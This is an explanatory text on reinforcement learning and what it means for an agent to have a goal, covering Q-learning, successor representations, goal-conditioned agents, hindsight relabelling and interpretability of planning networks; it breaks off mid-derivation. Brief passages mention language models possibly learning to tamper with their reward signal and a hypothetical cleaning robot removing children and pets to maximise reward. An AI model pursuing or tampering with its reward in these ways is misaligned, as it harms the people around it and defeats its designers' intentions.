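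Suppose the target is cell 4 and the agent happens to walk straight there on its first run. The step from 2 to 3 changes nothing, because the reward is 0 and so are the numbers for cell 3. The step from 3 to 4 raises Q(3, right) to 0.5. If the agent takes the same route again, the step from 2 to 3 raises Q(2, right) to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many runs Q(3, right) approaches 1 and Q(2, right) approaches 0.9.

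The value of cell 2 is therefore 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the target were cell 0, two steps away in the other direction. Someone who knew only this value couldn't tell which end of the corridor the agent was heading for. Abel and Ho note that values have no more meaning on their own than rewards do.

A defender of Q-learning can reply that the whole table contains more than one value. In cell 2, the number for going right is 0.9 and the number for going left is 0.729, which at least gives a direction. Someone with the complete table and a map of the corridor could even work out where the reward is, by rearranging the update:

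r = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

For the step from 2 to 3 this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and for the step from 3 to 4 it gives 1. So an observer could work out the target from the table. But the agent has no map and never does this calculation. It uses the numbers for one cell at a time, and in cell 2 they only make it step right. Parsons requires an end to be part of the actor's own view, so the observer's calculation isn't enough.

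### Moving the target

Q-learning is a model-free method, meaning that the agent doesn't learn to predict which states will follow from its actions. This makes it slow to adapt when the reward moves. Suppose the agent has learned all the numbers for a target in cell 4, and someone then moves the target to cell 0. If the agent makes no random moves, it first walks to cell 4 and gets no reward. It turns back, but the numbers in the middle of the corridor are still higher for going right, so it goes back and forth while they slowly fall. It reaches cell 0 after 22 moves, when two would have been enough. Even then the new reward has changed only one number, Q(1, left), and it takes further runs to update the others.

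The successor representation divides a value into two parts. One part predicts how often the agent will visit each state, and the other gives each state a reward weight. For a policy π, the predicted visits are

M(s, s′) = Eπ[1(S₁ = s′) + γ1(S₂ = s′) + γ²1(S₃ = s′) + … | S₀ = s]

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. So M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent can expect to arrive in s′ after starting in s, with later arrivals counting for less. If w(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, the value of s is

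V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)w(s′)

The agent can learn M with much the same update as before, counting visits in place of rewards.

An agent that always steps right from cell 2 reaches cell 3 after one step and cell 4, the end of the corridor, after two. If we stop counting there, its predicted visits to cells 0 to 4 are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9). If it always steps left, they are (0.9, 1, 0, 0, 0). With a weight of 1 on the last cell the agent reaches, cell 2 has a value of 0.9 under either policy, but the agent now represents the two cases differently.

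When the target moves, the agent needs to change only two weights, and it can immediately calculate that going right is worth 0. Knowing where to go instead is harder, because the predictions depend on the policy. An agent that has learned them only for going right has no prediction that leads to cell 0. If it has also kept the predictions for going left, it calculates that going left is worth 0.9 and turns round at once.

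A model-based agent learns a reward for each cell and a world model, here a map of where each step leads. Before it moves, it works out that two steps right lead to cell 4 and two steps left to cell 0. It then adds up the discounted rewards along each route. If the target moves, the agent changes the reward for two cells and plans again.

| Design | What the agent stores | What changes when the target moves |
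| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free (Q-learning) | A number for each state and action | Most of the numbers, through new experience |
| Successor representation | Predicted visits under a policy, and a reward weight for each state | Two weights, and also the predicted visits if no stored policy leads to the new target |
| Model-based | A map of where actions lead, and a reward for each state | Two rewards, after which the agent plans again |

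All three agents still have to find out that the target has moved. Psychologists make similar changes, such as moving the water in a maze, to test whether a rat is pursuing a goal or following a habit.

The planning agent comes closest to having an end. It predicts a future state and acts to reach it, and it can be wrong in the way Parsons requires. If its map still shows a reward in cell 4 after the reward is gone, it will go there and fail to reach the state it predicted. When the Q-learning agent makes the same trip, its only internal error is a value estimate that is too high.

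The planning agent picks whichever route has the highest total reward, so it would go to cell 0 instead of cell 4 if cell 0 offered a reward of 2. That doesn't by itself mean it isn't aiming at cell 4, because people also give up one end when a better one becomes available, and Parsons allows for a choice of ends. It does show that the planner's predictions are separate from its preferences. The map describes both cells equally well, and only the rewards lead the agent to one rather than the other.

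### Does the trained agent pursue reward?

According to the standard textbook, the agent's goal is to maximise reward. Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, has argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent pursues. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that partly agrees with him, summarises his view as the claim that reward causes an agent to pursue certain states, by shaping its dispositions, but need not be one of the things the agent pursues.

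In the corridor, reward affects the agent only through the training update. If training stops, the agent will keep walking to cell 4 whether or not a reward is waiting there. During training, the reward always came with other things, such as being in cell 4, having just moved right or, if the floor of cell 4 is red, reaching a red floor. An agent that pursued any of these would have received just as much reward as one that pursued reward itself, so knowing that training selects for high reward doesn't settle which of them the agent will pursue. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

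This argument works best for methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, because an agent trained that way need not contain any estimate of reward. It works less well for Q-learning, because the numbers in the table are predictions of return and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. In a small environment, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually lowers α, these predictions converge to the best achievable returns. A planner that scores each imagined future with a reward function pursues reward even more literally.

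Some of the disagreement is about the word "agent", which can mean the learning algorithm or the policy it produces. An algorithm can push a policy towards higher reward without the policy aiming at reward. For this reason, one contributor to *Reward is the optimization target*, an online exchange about Turner's claim, recommends distinguishing policies from agents. The exchange also describes another pressure towards higher reward, since researchers choose among training methods by how much reward the resulting agents get. The designers of Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model, put a lot of effort into this selection. But a comment in the exchange argues that such selection is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

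*Two notions of a goal* raises a more substantial objection by distinguishing target states, which an agent's actions aim to achieve, from success metrics, which measure how valuable a state is. The essay accepts that agents don't usually learn to treat reward as a target state, but argues that reward is still a success metric. An agent that keeps learning needs a common measure to choose between what it already knows to be good and the chance of finding something better. The essay adds that, on the dominant view in neuroscience, animals compare options using a common currency of value.

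The distinction is useful and doesn't undermine Turner's main point. But the essay defines a reinforcement-learning agent's target states as the states its learned policy leads it to pursue. By that definition, cell 4 is a target state for the Q-learning agent, even though the agent doesn't represent cell 4 as the place it is going, as Parsons would require.

Turner's argument is also weaker for language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. Because that text discusses reward, they already have a concept of it, unlike a small network that starts with random weights. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen a tendency to pursue reward, or even to tamper with the reward signal.

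### Could reward produce a represented end?

Even if an agent need not pursue reward, reward might still cause it to develop a representation of something else. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that perception, memory, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence can be explained by how they help an agent get more reward. This claim is about what an agent will develop while maximising a reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express.

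Their main example is a squirrel that minimises hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and mislead other squirrels about them. Choosing hiding places is planning, and if the environment is hard enough, the squirrel can learn to plan by minimising hunger, without a separate reward for planning. So a squirrel might come to represent a future store of nuts because squirrels that do so eat better in winter.

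The corridor example is compatible with this. A five-cell corridor is so easy that a table of numbers gets as much reward as a planner, so reward alone does not favor anything more sophisticated. Silver and colleagues expect sophisticated abilities to appear only in rich environments. They don't guarantee how quickly or to what degree, since that depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions.

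"Reward is enough" gives weaker evidence about planning than its examples suggest. It cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess from rewards for winning and losing. AlphaZero discovered a great deal about both games, but its designers supplied the search procedure it used to look ahead. The squirrel in another of the paper's examples presumably plans, but evolution gave it a brain already suited to planning.

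In another example, Silver and colleagues argue that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn about utensils, and even learn to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. Glukhov argues that people would have to add constraints to prevent this, and that much of the intelligence would therefore come from those people. This is a good reason not to rely on a simple reward, but it doesn't show that reward can't produce planning, since the robot would need to plan quite well to remove them all.

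Glukhov also considers the hypothesis a new version of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by an organism's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had said that their agents differ because they can construct and use an internal state. According to Glukhov, even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but treated them as secondary. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) argues that external reward alone fails to guide agents towards internal representations that generalise. One of its examples is an agent that keeps trying to walk through a wall because a flawed reward favours the next room. Whether reward alone can produce useful internal states is partly an empirical question, which researchers can now study by looking inside some trained networks.

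### Plans in networks trained on reward

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A lookup table would be impractical because there are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and a player on an open board of 64 squares, and each new level has its own walls and targets.

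*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a network's internal activity contains a plan. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure. It learned from 250 million steps of play, and it does several rounds of internal computation before each move. For every square, Bush and colleagues asked whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the player would later step onto it and from where. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answers from the network's activity at that square alone.

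The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

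A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, just as an observer can find the target in a Q-table. So Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity directly. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added activity patterns that meant "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The network then led the player along the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of its three layers they changed. Attempts to make it push a box the long way succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. With random patterns, average success rates in the two tests ranged from 4 to 34 per cent.

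Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design in more detail. They found that particular parts of its memory, which they call path channels, hold the planned moves for each square. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels that the network solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. (Part of this difference is due to the number of channels, but erasing only 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent.)

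The network's weights extend a planned path one square at a time in the direction of movement. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the path and removes it, so that another path can take over. This amounts to part of a world model, even though nobody trained the network to predict the next state. It is also some evidence that reward can teach an agent about walls. But the network learned this in one game, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

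The reward during training included a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of this penalty in the strength of the planned paths. The network does prefer short routes, but only because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. By exploiting this mechanism, they could make the network choose the longer of two paths. This fits Turner's argument well, because the reward made the network favour short routes without making it weigh the penalty for each step. But reward isn't entirely absent from the network, which has a separate output that estimates the return.

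The Sokoban network represents the target squares and plans routes that finish there, which is much more than a Q-table contains. But the targets are visible on the board in every level. If the agent in the corridor could see its target, it could keep separate numbers for each target and turn the correct way without relearning. The Sokoban network adds the route, an internal prediction of future pushes that helps determine its next move.

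Chess provides evidence that a plan inside a network doesn't always control what the network does. The network that selects moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, can look ahead even when the program's search is switched off. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) finds that the network considers moves up to the seventh in a sequence. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity at each of the network's layers into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Almost half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

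The look-ahead was working in these positions, since the network represented the later moves of the winning line and interfering with that representation affected the probability of the right first move. But the last layers favoured safer moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. So finding a future state represented somewhere in a network isn't enough to show that the network aims at it. For Parsons, action has to be oriented toward the end, and in these puzzles the network represented the winning line but played something else.

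Leela's network doesn't learn from reward alone, because its training target for moves comes from an explicit look-ahead search. Language models are even further from learning by reward alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes of a language model's activity can recover the agent's position, the location of its goal and plans of several steps. But such models may have learned to represent goals from text, so this finding is weak evidence of what reward can produce by itself.

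### Is reward a condition of action?

Reward helped create the Sokoban network's plans, but it is less clear where reward belongs in Parsons's scheme. Any answer is an interpretation, because neither Parsons nor Sutton and Barto applied the scheme to learning algorithms. Under Sutton and Barto's rule for drawing the agent's boundary, reward resembles a condition, because the agent in the corridor can't choose where the reward is, just as it can't move the walls. Silver and colleagues similarly describe reward as a special observation from the environment.

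However, a wall limits where an agent can go, whatever it is trying to do, whereas a reward makes one outcome better than another. Without a reward, the agent would have no reason to learn to go anywhere in particular. In Parsons's scheme, that kind of selection comes from ends and normative orientations. The penalty for each step in Sokoban, for example, resembles a standard of efficiency more than a wall.

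The rule's answer also depends on where one draws the boundary. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto allow a complicated robot to contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the states that a lower-level agent faces. If the high-level agent also set the rewards, they would be conditions for the lower-level agent, but the robot as a whole would have chosen them. Living things raise a related difficulty. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that biological agents typically have no fixed reward function, because what counts as rewarding depends on their current goals. In that case the end helps to determine the reward, so it would be odd to call the reward a condition that the actor simply finds.

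Parsons's emphasis on the actor's point of view suggests a further objection to calling reward a condition. While an agent is learning, reward is something it faces and can't alter, so "condition" is a reasonable description. But a trained Sokoban network chooses its moves from the board and its own memory, and it would choose the same moves if nobody calculated a reward. By then, reward is part of its history. In each new level, the network faces walls, boxes and targets. It can't move the walls or the targets, so both are conditions by Sutton and Barto's rule, but its plans go around the walls and finish at the targets.

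## How does a goal-conditioned agent take a goal as input?

The Sokoban network receives its targets as part of the state, marked on the board. A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of its goal as a separate input, so it can act differently in the same state when the goal is different.

The goal space, written G, is the set of goal descriptions the agent can receive, and g is one of them. In the corridor, G could be the five cells. The policy, the reward and the value function all take g as an extra argument:

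| Function | Standard form | Goal-conditioned form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | π(a \| s) | π(a \| s, g) |
| Reward | r(s, a) | r(s, a, g) |
| Value function | V(s) | V(s, g) |

The rules of the environment don't depend on the goal g, so a step to the right leads to the same cell whatever the agent is trying to reach.

The agent learns to get a high return on average across goals, so it maximises

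E[r(s₀, a₀, g) + γr(s₁, a₁, g) + γ²r(s₂, a₂, g) + …]

where the average covers the choice of goal as well as the agent's actions and their outcomes. According to Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the experimenter normally sets the goals and provides the reward function for each one. In training, this usually means that a program draws a goal at random before each attempt. After training, a user or another program supplies g, and nobody has to calculate a reward. (Some agents choose their own goals, and Colas and colleagues call these autotelic.)

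Mathematically, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a larger state. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) shows how to turn any goal-conditioned task into a standard Markov decision process whose states are pairs (s, g). The corridor then has 25 states, and g stays the same throughout an attempt. But one part of each state now describes another state, which the agent may not have reached yet, and the standard definition doesn't require this.

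*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces the current form of this method to three works published in 1993, 2015 and 2017.

### Counting the steps to every goal

The earliest of them is by the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling, whose paper *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) introduced an algorithm called DG-learning, for "distance to goal". It is meant for agents whose destination keeps changing, such as delivery robots. The agent keeps a table of estimates, D(s, a, g), of how many steps it will take to get from state s to goal g if it starts with action a and then acts as well as it can.

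If the agent is already at g, the distance is 0. Otherwise, when it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it updates the table in much the same way as in Q-learning:

D(s, a, g) ← (1 − α)D(s, a, g) + α[1 + min D(s′, a′, g)]

The 1 is for the step the agent has just taken, and the minimum is the shortest estimated distance from s′ to the goal. To act, the agent looks up its current state and goal and picks the action with the lowest estimated distance.

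The agent can make this update for every goal after each step, including goals it wasn't trying to reach. Suppose it steps right from cell 2 to cell 3 in the corridor, which takes it one step closer to cells 3 and 4 and one step further from cells 0 and 1. With enough experience, the numbers for going right from cell 2 settle at 1 for cell 3, 2 for cell 4, 3 for cell 1 and 4 for cell 0. An agent that has only tried to reach cell 4 can therefore learn a lot about how to reach cell 0.

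*Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (Ashar, 1994), a master's project that Kaelbling supervised, repeated her comparison of DG-learning with Q-learning. The agent moved around a grid of 100 cells, landing on the intended cell one time in five and otherwise on one of that cell's neighbours. With a single fixed goal, the two methods did about equally well. When the goal changed after every success, the DG-learning agent reached a goal about every 14 steps and the Q-learning agent about every 187. An agent with the best possible policy needed about 10.

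The Q-learning agent also received the goal as part of its state, so the goal input doesn't explain the difference. The difference more likely arose because DG-learning updated the numbers for all 100 goals after each step, while ordinary Q-learning updates only the number for the current goal.

Ashar remarks that an agent that does this implicitly learns a world model, because the table eventually holds the distance between every pair of states. In the corridor, where steps never fail, D(s, a, g) is 1 only if action a leads straight from s to g, so the table also records where each action leads, which the Q-table did not.

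The drawback is the table's size, because it needs a number for every combination of state, action and goal. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling shrinks the table by choosing some states as landmarks. For a distant goal, the agent looks up the next landmark on the way and uses it as a temporary goal. It rarely passes through that landmark, because it switches to the following one as soon as it enters a new region. In Ashar's tests, this version did worse than plain DG-learning on the 100-cell grid and better on a 400-cell one.

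### Redirecting the agent in the corridor

The corridor agent from the previous section had one value for each cell, but with a goal input it has one for each pair of cell and goal. If reaching the goal g earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Current cell | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
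| 0 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

Each value is γᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of steps from the cell to the goal. The last column contains the values the earlier agent learned for a target in cell 4.

Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and g is 4. Cell 3 has a value of 1 in that column and cell 1 has a value of 0.81, so the agent steps right. If someone changes g to 0, the agent uses the first column, where cell 3 has a value of 0.81 and cell 1 has a value of 1, and it steps left. No number in the table has changed, and the agent hasn't received any reward. (An agent that doesn't know where its steps lead can do the same with a table of Q(s, a, g). For g = 4, right is worth 0.9 and left 0.729, and for g = 0 these two numbers swap.)

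The Q-learning agent needed 22 moves to reach cell 0 after its target moved, and the goal-conditioned agent needs two. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Q-learning agent had to discover the change, whereas somebody tells the goal-conditioned agent where to go. If the reward moved to cell 0 and g stayed at 4, the goal-conditioned agent would still go to cell 4.

The value of cell 2 is still 0.9 for both ends of the corridor, but each 0.9 is now a prediction about a particular future state, the goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Universal Value Function Approximators* that with this kind of reward, V(s, g) is roughly the chance that an agent in s will get to g if it tries, with later arrivals counting for less.

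### One network for all goals

A table works for five cells but not for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. Schaul and colleagues therefore train neural networks to estimate V(s, g), which they call universal value function approximators. An earlier system, Horde, learned a separate value function for each goal. Schaul and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because nearby goals have similar values, just as nearby states do.

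Their method has two stages. They first arrange the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then look for a short list of numbers for each row, φ(s), and another for each column, ψ(g), such that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results approximately gives back the values:

V(s, g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

These lists are called embeddings. Suppose a building has two rooms, and the value is 0.8 when the agent and the goal are in the same room and 0.3 when they aren't. Every state in the left room can have the embedding (1, 0), and every state in the right room (0, 1). Goals in the left room get (0.8, 0.3), and goals in the right room get (0.3, 0.8). For an agent on the left with a goal on the right, the formula gives the correct value, 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.3. With 50 cells in each room, the embeddings take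 400 numbers, while a table with a value for every pair of state and goal would take 10,000.

Schaul and colleagues found something similar in a maze with four rooms. When each embedding had three numbers, two of them together seemed to encode the room, and the third seemed to separate corners from the inside of a room.

This first stage can fill in the value for a familiar state and a familiar goal that have never occurred together. It can't handle a new goal, because a new goal has no column in the table. In the second stage, Schaul and colleagues train one network to produce φ(s) from a description of the state, and another to produce ψ(g) from a description of the goal. The second network can then produce an embedding for a new goal from its description. In their tests, learning in two stages was about ten times faster than training a network on the values directly.

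They tested new goals in two ways, scoring policies from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. In a small room with deadly lava, the networks learned from a random half of the possible goals, and their value estimates for the other half were accurate enough to be useful. In the harder test, which used the four-room maze, all the training goals were in three rooms and all the test goals were in the fourth. The policy scored 0.24, give or take 0.08, which is clearly better than chance but far from optimal.

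The agent had encountered the fourth room's cells as states, though, and its networks processed states and goals with some of the same features. What it had learned about being in a cell could therefore help it reach that cell. In *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, Arora (2024) extended the method to agents that choose between several learned skills, and repeated the test with 25 training goals. This agent reached goals in the fourth room in close to the fewest possible steps, but the comparison used only three such goals.

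In these experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave the networks correct values to learn from. They also tried learning from experience in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat the pellet at a given position on the screen. They used Horde to train 150 separate value functions, and used 29 of those to train the universal one. For five other pellets, the universal function's values looked much like those Horde had learned directly, but Schaul and colleagues report no score for how well the agent played.

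### Learning from missed goals

A reward given only for success is easy to write for any goal, but an untrained agent may never receive it. A robot arm that moves at random, for instance, will hardly ever put a box where the goal requires. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) address this by using failures as examples of success at a different goal. They compare such a failure to a hockey shot that misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further right.

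Each attempt starts with a random state and a random goal g. The agent follows its current policy, with some random variation. A program then stores every step in memory along with g and the reward for g. It also picks a second goal, g′, that the agent did achieve. In the simplest version, g′ is the state at the end of the attempt. The program stores all the steps again with g′ in place of g and recalculates their rewards. The agent then learns from random samples of this memory.

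Suppose the corridor agent has the goal of reaching cell 4 but walks from cell 2 to cell 0. Both steps have a reward of 0 with g = 4, but the second step has a reward of 1 with g′ = 0. The agent therefore learns from the attempt how to reach cell 0, which it will need to know when cell 0 is the goal.

This works because a goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. It also requires a rule that, given any state, returns a goal achieved in that state. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that it needs access to the reward function for every goal.

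Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets a reward of −1 for every step until the rows match. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 rows. With relabelled goals, it solved puzzles of up to 50 bits, which allow about a quadrillion. The agent only has to flip the bits that differ, but in a long row it rarely reaches the target by chance, and relabelling gives it other successes to learn from.

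The main experiments used three tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The goal was the desired position of the object. An attempt succeeded if the object ended up within 7 centimetres of the target, or within 20 centimetres for sliding.

Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. A version with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states made some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly. For sliding, this required choosing g′ from states later in the same attempt instead of always using the final state. For lifting, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, though Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets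 were on the table.

They then used the lifting policy on a real robot without further training, and it succeeded in two out of five trials. It had learned from exact positions in the simulator and couldn't cope with small errors in locating the real box from camera images. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five.

Relabelling also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal. The arm learned even faster if it practised with many goals, so they recommend training it that way even when only one goal matters.

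### The goal input and Parsons's end

The robot arm's goal resembles an end in Parsons's sense in several ways. It describes a state of affairs, namely the box at a certain position. The description is incomplete, because it leaves out where the arm should finish, but Parsons's student also starts with only a general idea of the paper. (Later systems accept less specific goals. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses sets of states, and Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, use sets of logical statements.)

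The goal state also normally lies in the future. Andrychowicz and colleagues discard any starting position in which the object is already at the target, so the agent always has something left to do, as Parsons requires. But the same three coordinates could also describe where the box is now. They refer to the future only because of how the agent uses them.

The agent has the goal g before it acts and keeps it throughout the attempt. A reward comes after each action, so the first reward arrives too late to guide the first action. A standard value function can guide that action, but it doesn't specify a state for the agent to reach.

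The goal also helps determine what the agent does. Anyone can test this by keeping the state fixed, changing g and seeing whether the action changes. In the Sokoban network, researchers had to find the plan inside the network and alter it to test whether it affected the agent's actions. A goal-conditioned network could in principle learn to ignore g, but it could not then reach different goals from the same starting point.

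The agent can also miss its goal. In three of the first five trials, the real robot failed to put the box where g required because of an error about the box's position. Parsons requires that error be possible, and an error about the situation is the most familiar kind. Relabelling, which turns whatever happened into the goal, doesn't remove these failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep every attempt in memory with its original goal, so a failed attempt still counts as a failure. The substituted goal affects only later learning, because the agent didn't have it while acting.

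A goal input also separates an end from a normative orientation better than a plain reward does. In the earlier maze, an agent with γ at 0.9 preferred a short cut, which left it stuck half the time, over a longer, safe route. A DG-learning agent takes the safe route because the average number of steps by the short cut is infinite. Both agents have the same goal g but use different standards to choose a route to it.

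### Where the reward remains

The goal-conditioned equations still contain a reward, r(s, a, g), and both Schaul and colleagues and Andrychowicz and colleagues use one in training, but this reward is derived from a description of the desired state. For the robot arm, a program compares the object's position with g and gives 0 if they are close enough and −1 if they aren't. Colas and colleagues note that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards but has no access to the function that produces them. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a goal-conditioned agent does know its reward function.

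But g doesn't determine what the agent will do with it. Suppose we train a second corridor agent with a reward of −1 whenever it arrives at g. Given g = 4, this agent learns to avoid cell 4, whereas the first agent learns to approach it when given the same input. Colas and colleagues account for this by defining a goal as a description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In their view, both this function and the policy give the goal its meaning.

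In a less artificial example, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced a robot arm's test for success with rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. The goals were the same, but the arm failed to learn any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, presumably because moving the box the wrong way reduced its reward.

Kaelbling describes DG-learning as having no reward function, since the goal is "explicitly named". The agent does receive no reward from the environment, but negating every distance turns the update into Q-learning with a reward of −1 per step and no discount. The algorithm supplies this reward itself, and only the rule that the distance from g to g is 0 distinguishes one goal from another. Later methods also learn distances between states, or learn which states tend to follow which.

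### Goals that describe no state

Many systems use a goal input that doesn't describe anything. Colas and colleagues include agents that receive a label for one of several tasks, usually a list of zeros with a single 1. In one of their examples, the label determines whether the agent is rewarded for reaching guitars or keys.

The corridor agent could work this way too. Suppose task A rewards it for reaching cell 0 and task B for reaching cell 4. After training, it goes left when it receives A and right when it receives B, as if it had received the cell numbers. But the letters contain no information about the cells, so the agent would have learned just as well if we had swapped them before training. If we now give it a new label, C, it has no basis for choosing which cell to go to.

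An agent that receives a description of a state can do better with a new goal, as the test in the fourth room showed. Arbitrary labels could not have produced that result, because a label for a new cell would have had nothing in common with those the agent already knew.

The distinction is less clear for an agent that uses a lookup table. In Kaelbling's table, a cell's number only selects a column, and a letter would work equally well. In their simplest tests, Schaul and colleagues also represented each cell as a list of 0s with a single 1. Such an input describes cell 4 because the agent receives the same input when it is in cell 4, and because training treats a match between the goal and the current state as success. In a network that uses the same features for states and goals, this connection also exists inside the agent and affects how it handles new goals.

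Colas and colleagues even count a set of weights for balancing several objectives as a goal. One of their examples is Agent57, which plays Atari games and chooses before each attempt how much weight to give to exploring relative to scoring points. No state of the game counts as reaching a particular balance, so the agent can neither reach it nor fail to reach it. In Parsons's terms, such a weighting is closer to a normative orientation than to an end.

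## Can a goal be pursued without any reward?

To reward an agent for reaching a goal, someone has to decide when a state is close enough to count. For a box on a table, a limit of a few centimetres will do, but it is much harder to write a rule for when two camera images show the same situation.

One early solution was to learn the comparison too. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate the distance between two states from the number of steps an agent takes to get from one to the other and back. The agent received a reward of 1 once its estimated distance to the goal fell below a threshold. Several other methods use no threshold or reward, and choose actions directly from a learned relation between states.

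### Copying what once led to the goal

Goal-conditioned imitation is the simplest of these methods. It starts from recordings of earlier attempts, which need not have succeeded. Hindsight relabelling labels these attempts with goals they did reach. A network then learns to predict the recorded agent's action from a state and a goal. To pursue a goal g, the new agent takes the actions that usually came before g in the recordings.

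Suppose the only recording from the corridor visits cells 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The recorded agent left cell 2 twice, once to the left and once to the right, and reached cell 4 after both moves. An imitator with g = 4 will go left from cell 2 half the time, because it has learned which actions preceded cell 4 but not which gets there sooner.

Even so, the goal input makes a large difference. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that learn from recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. Plain imitation, with no goal input, scored 0 out of 100 in two medium and two large mazes. Goal-conditioned imitation scored 58 and 67 in the medium mazes, and 32 and 37 in the large ones.

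### Telling real futures from random ones

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues propose, also learns from what happened after each action, but it compares actions instead of copying them. A network takes a state, an action and a second state as input, and learns to tell whether the second state came later in the same attempt or was drawn at random from the agent's experience. Half of the training examples are of each kind.

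To pick the real later state, a program chooses how far ahead to look. With γ = 0.9, it takes the next state with probability 0.1, the one after that with probability 0.09, and so on, with each probability 0.9 times the last. The chance that it picks a particular state g is therefore

P(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)[Pr(S₁ = g) + γPr(S₂ = g) + γ²Pr(S₃ = g) + …]

where S₁ is the state right after action a. This is the discounted probability of being in g. For the random examples, the chance of picking g is simply its share of the agent's experience, P(g).

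When real and random examples are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example containing s, a and g is real:

Pr(real | s, a, g) = P(g | s, a) / [P(g | s, a) + P(g)]

The network calculates a score f(s, a, g) and turns it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ). If it has learned to classify perfectly, the two probabilities are equal, and rearranging gives

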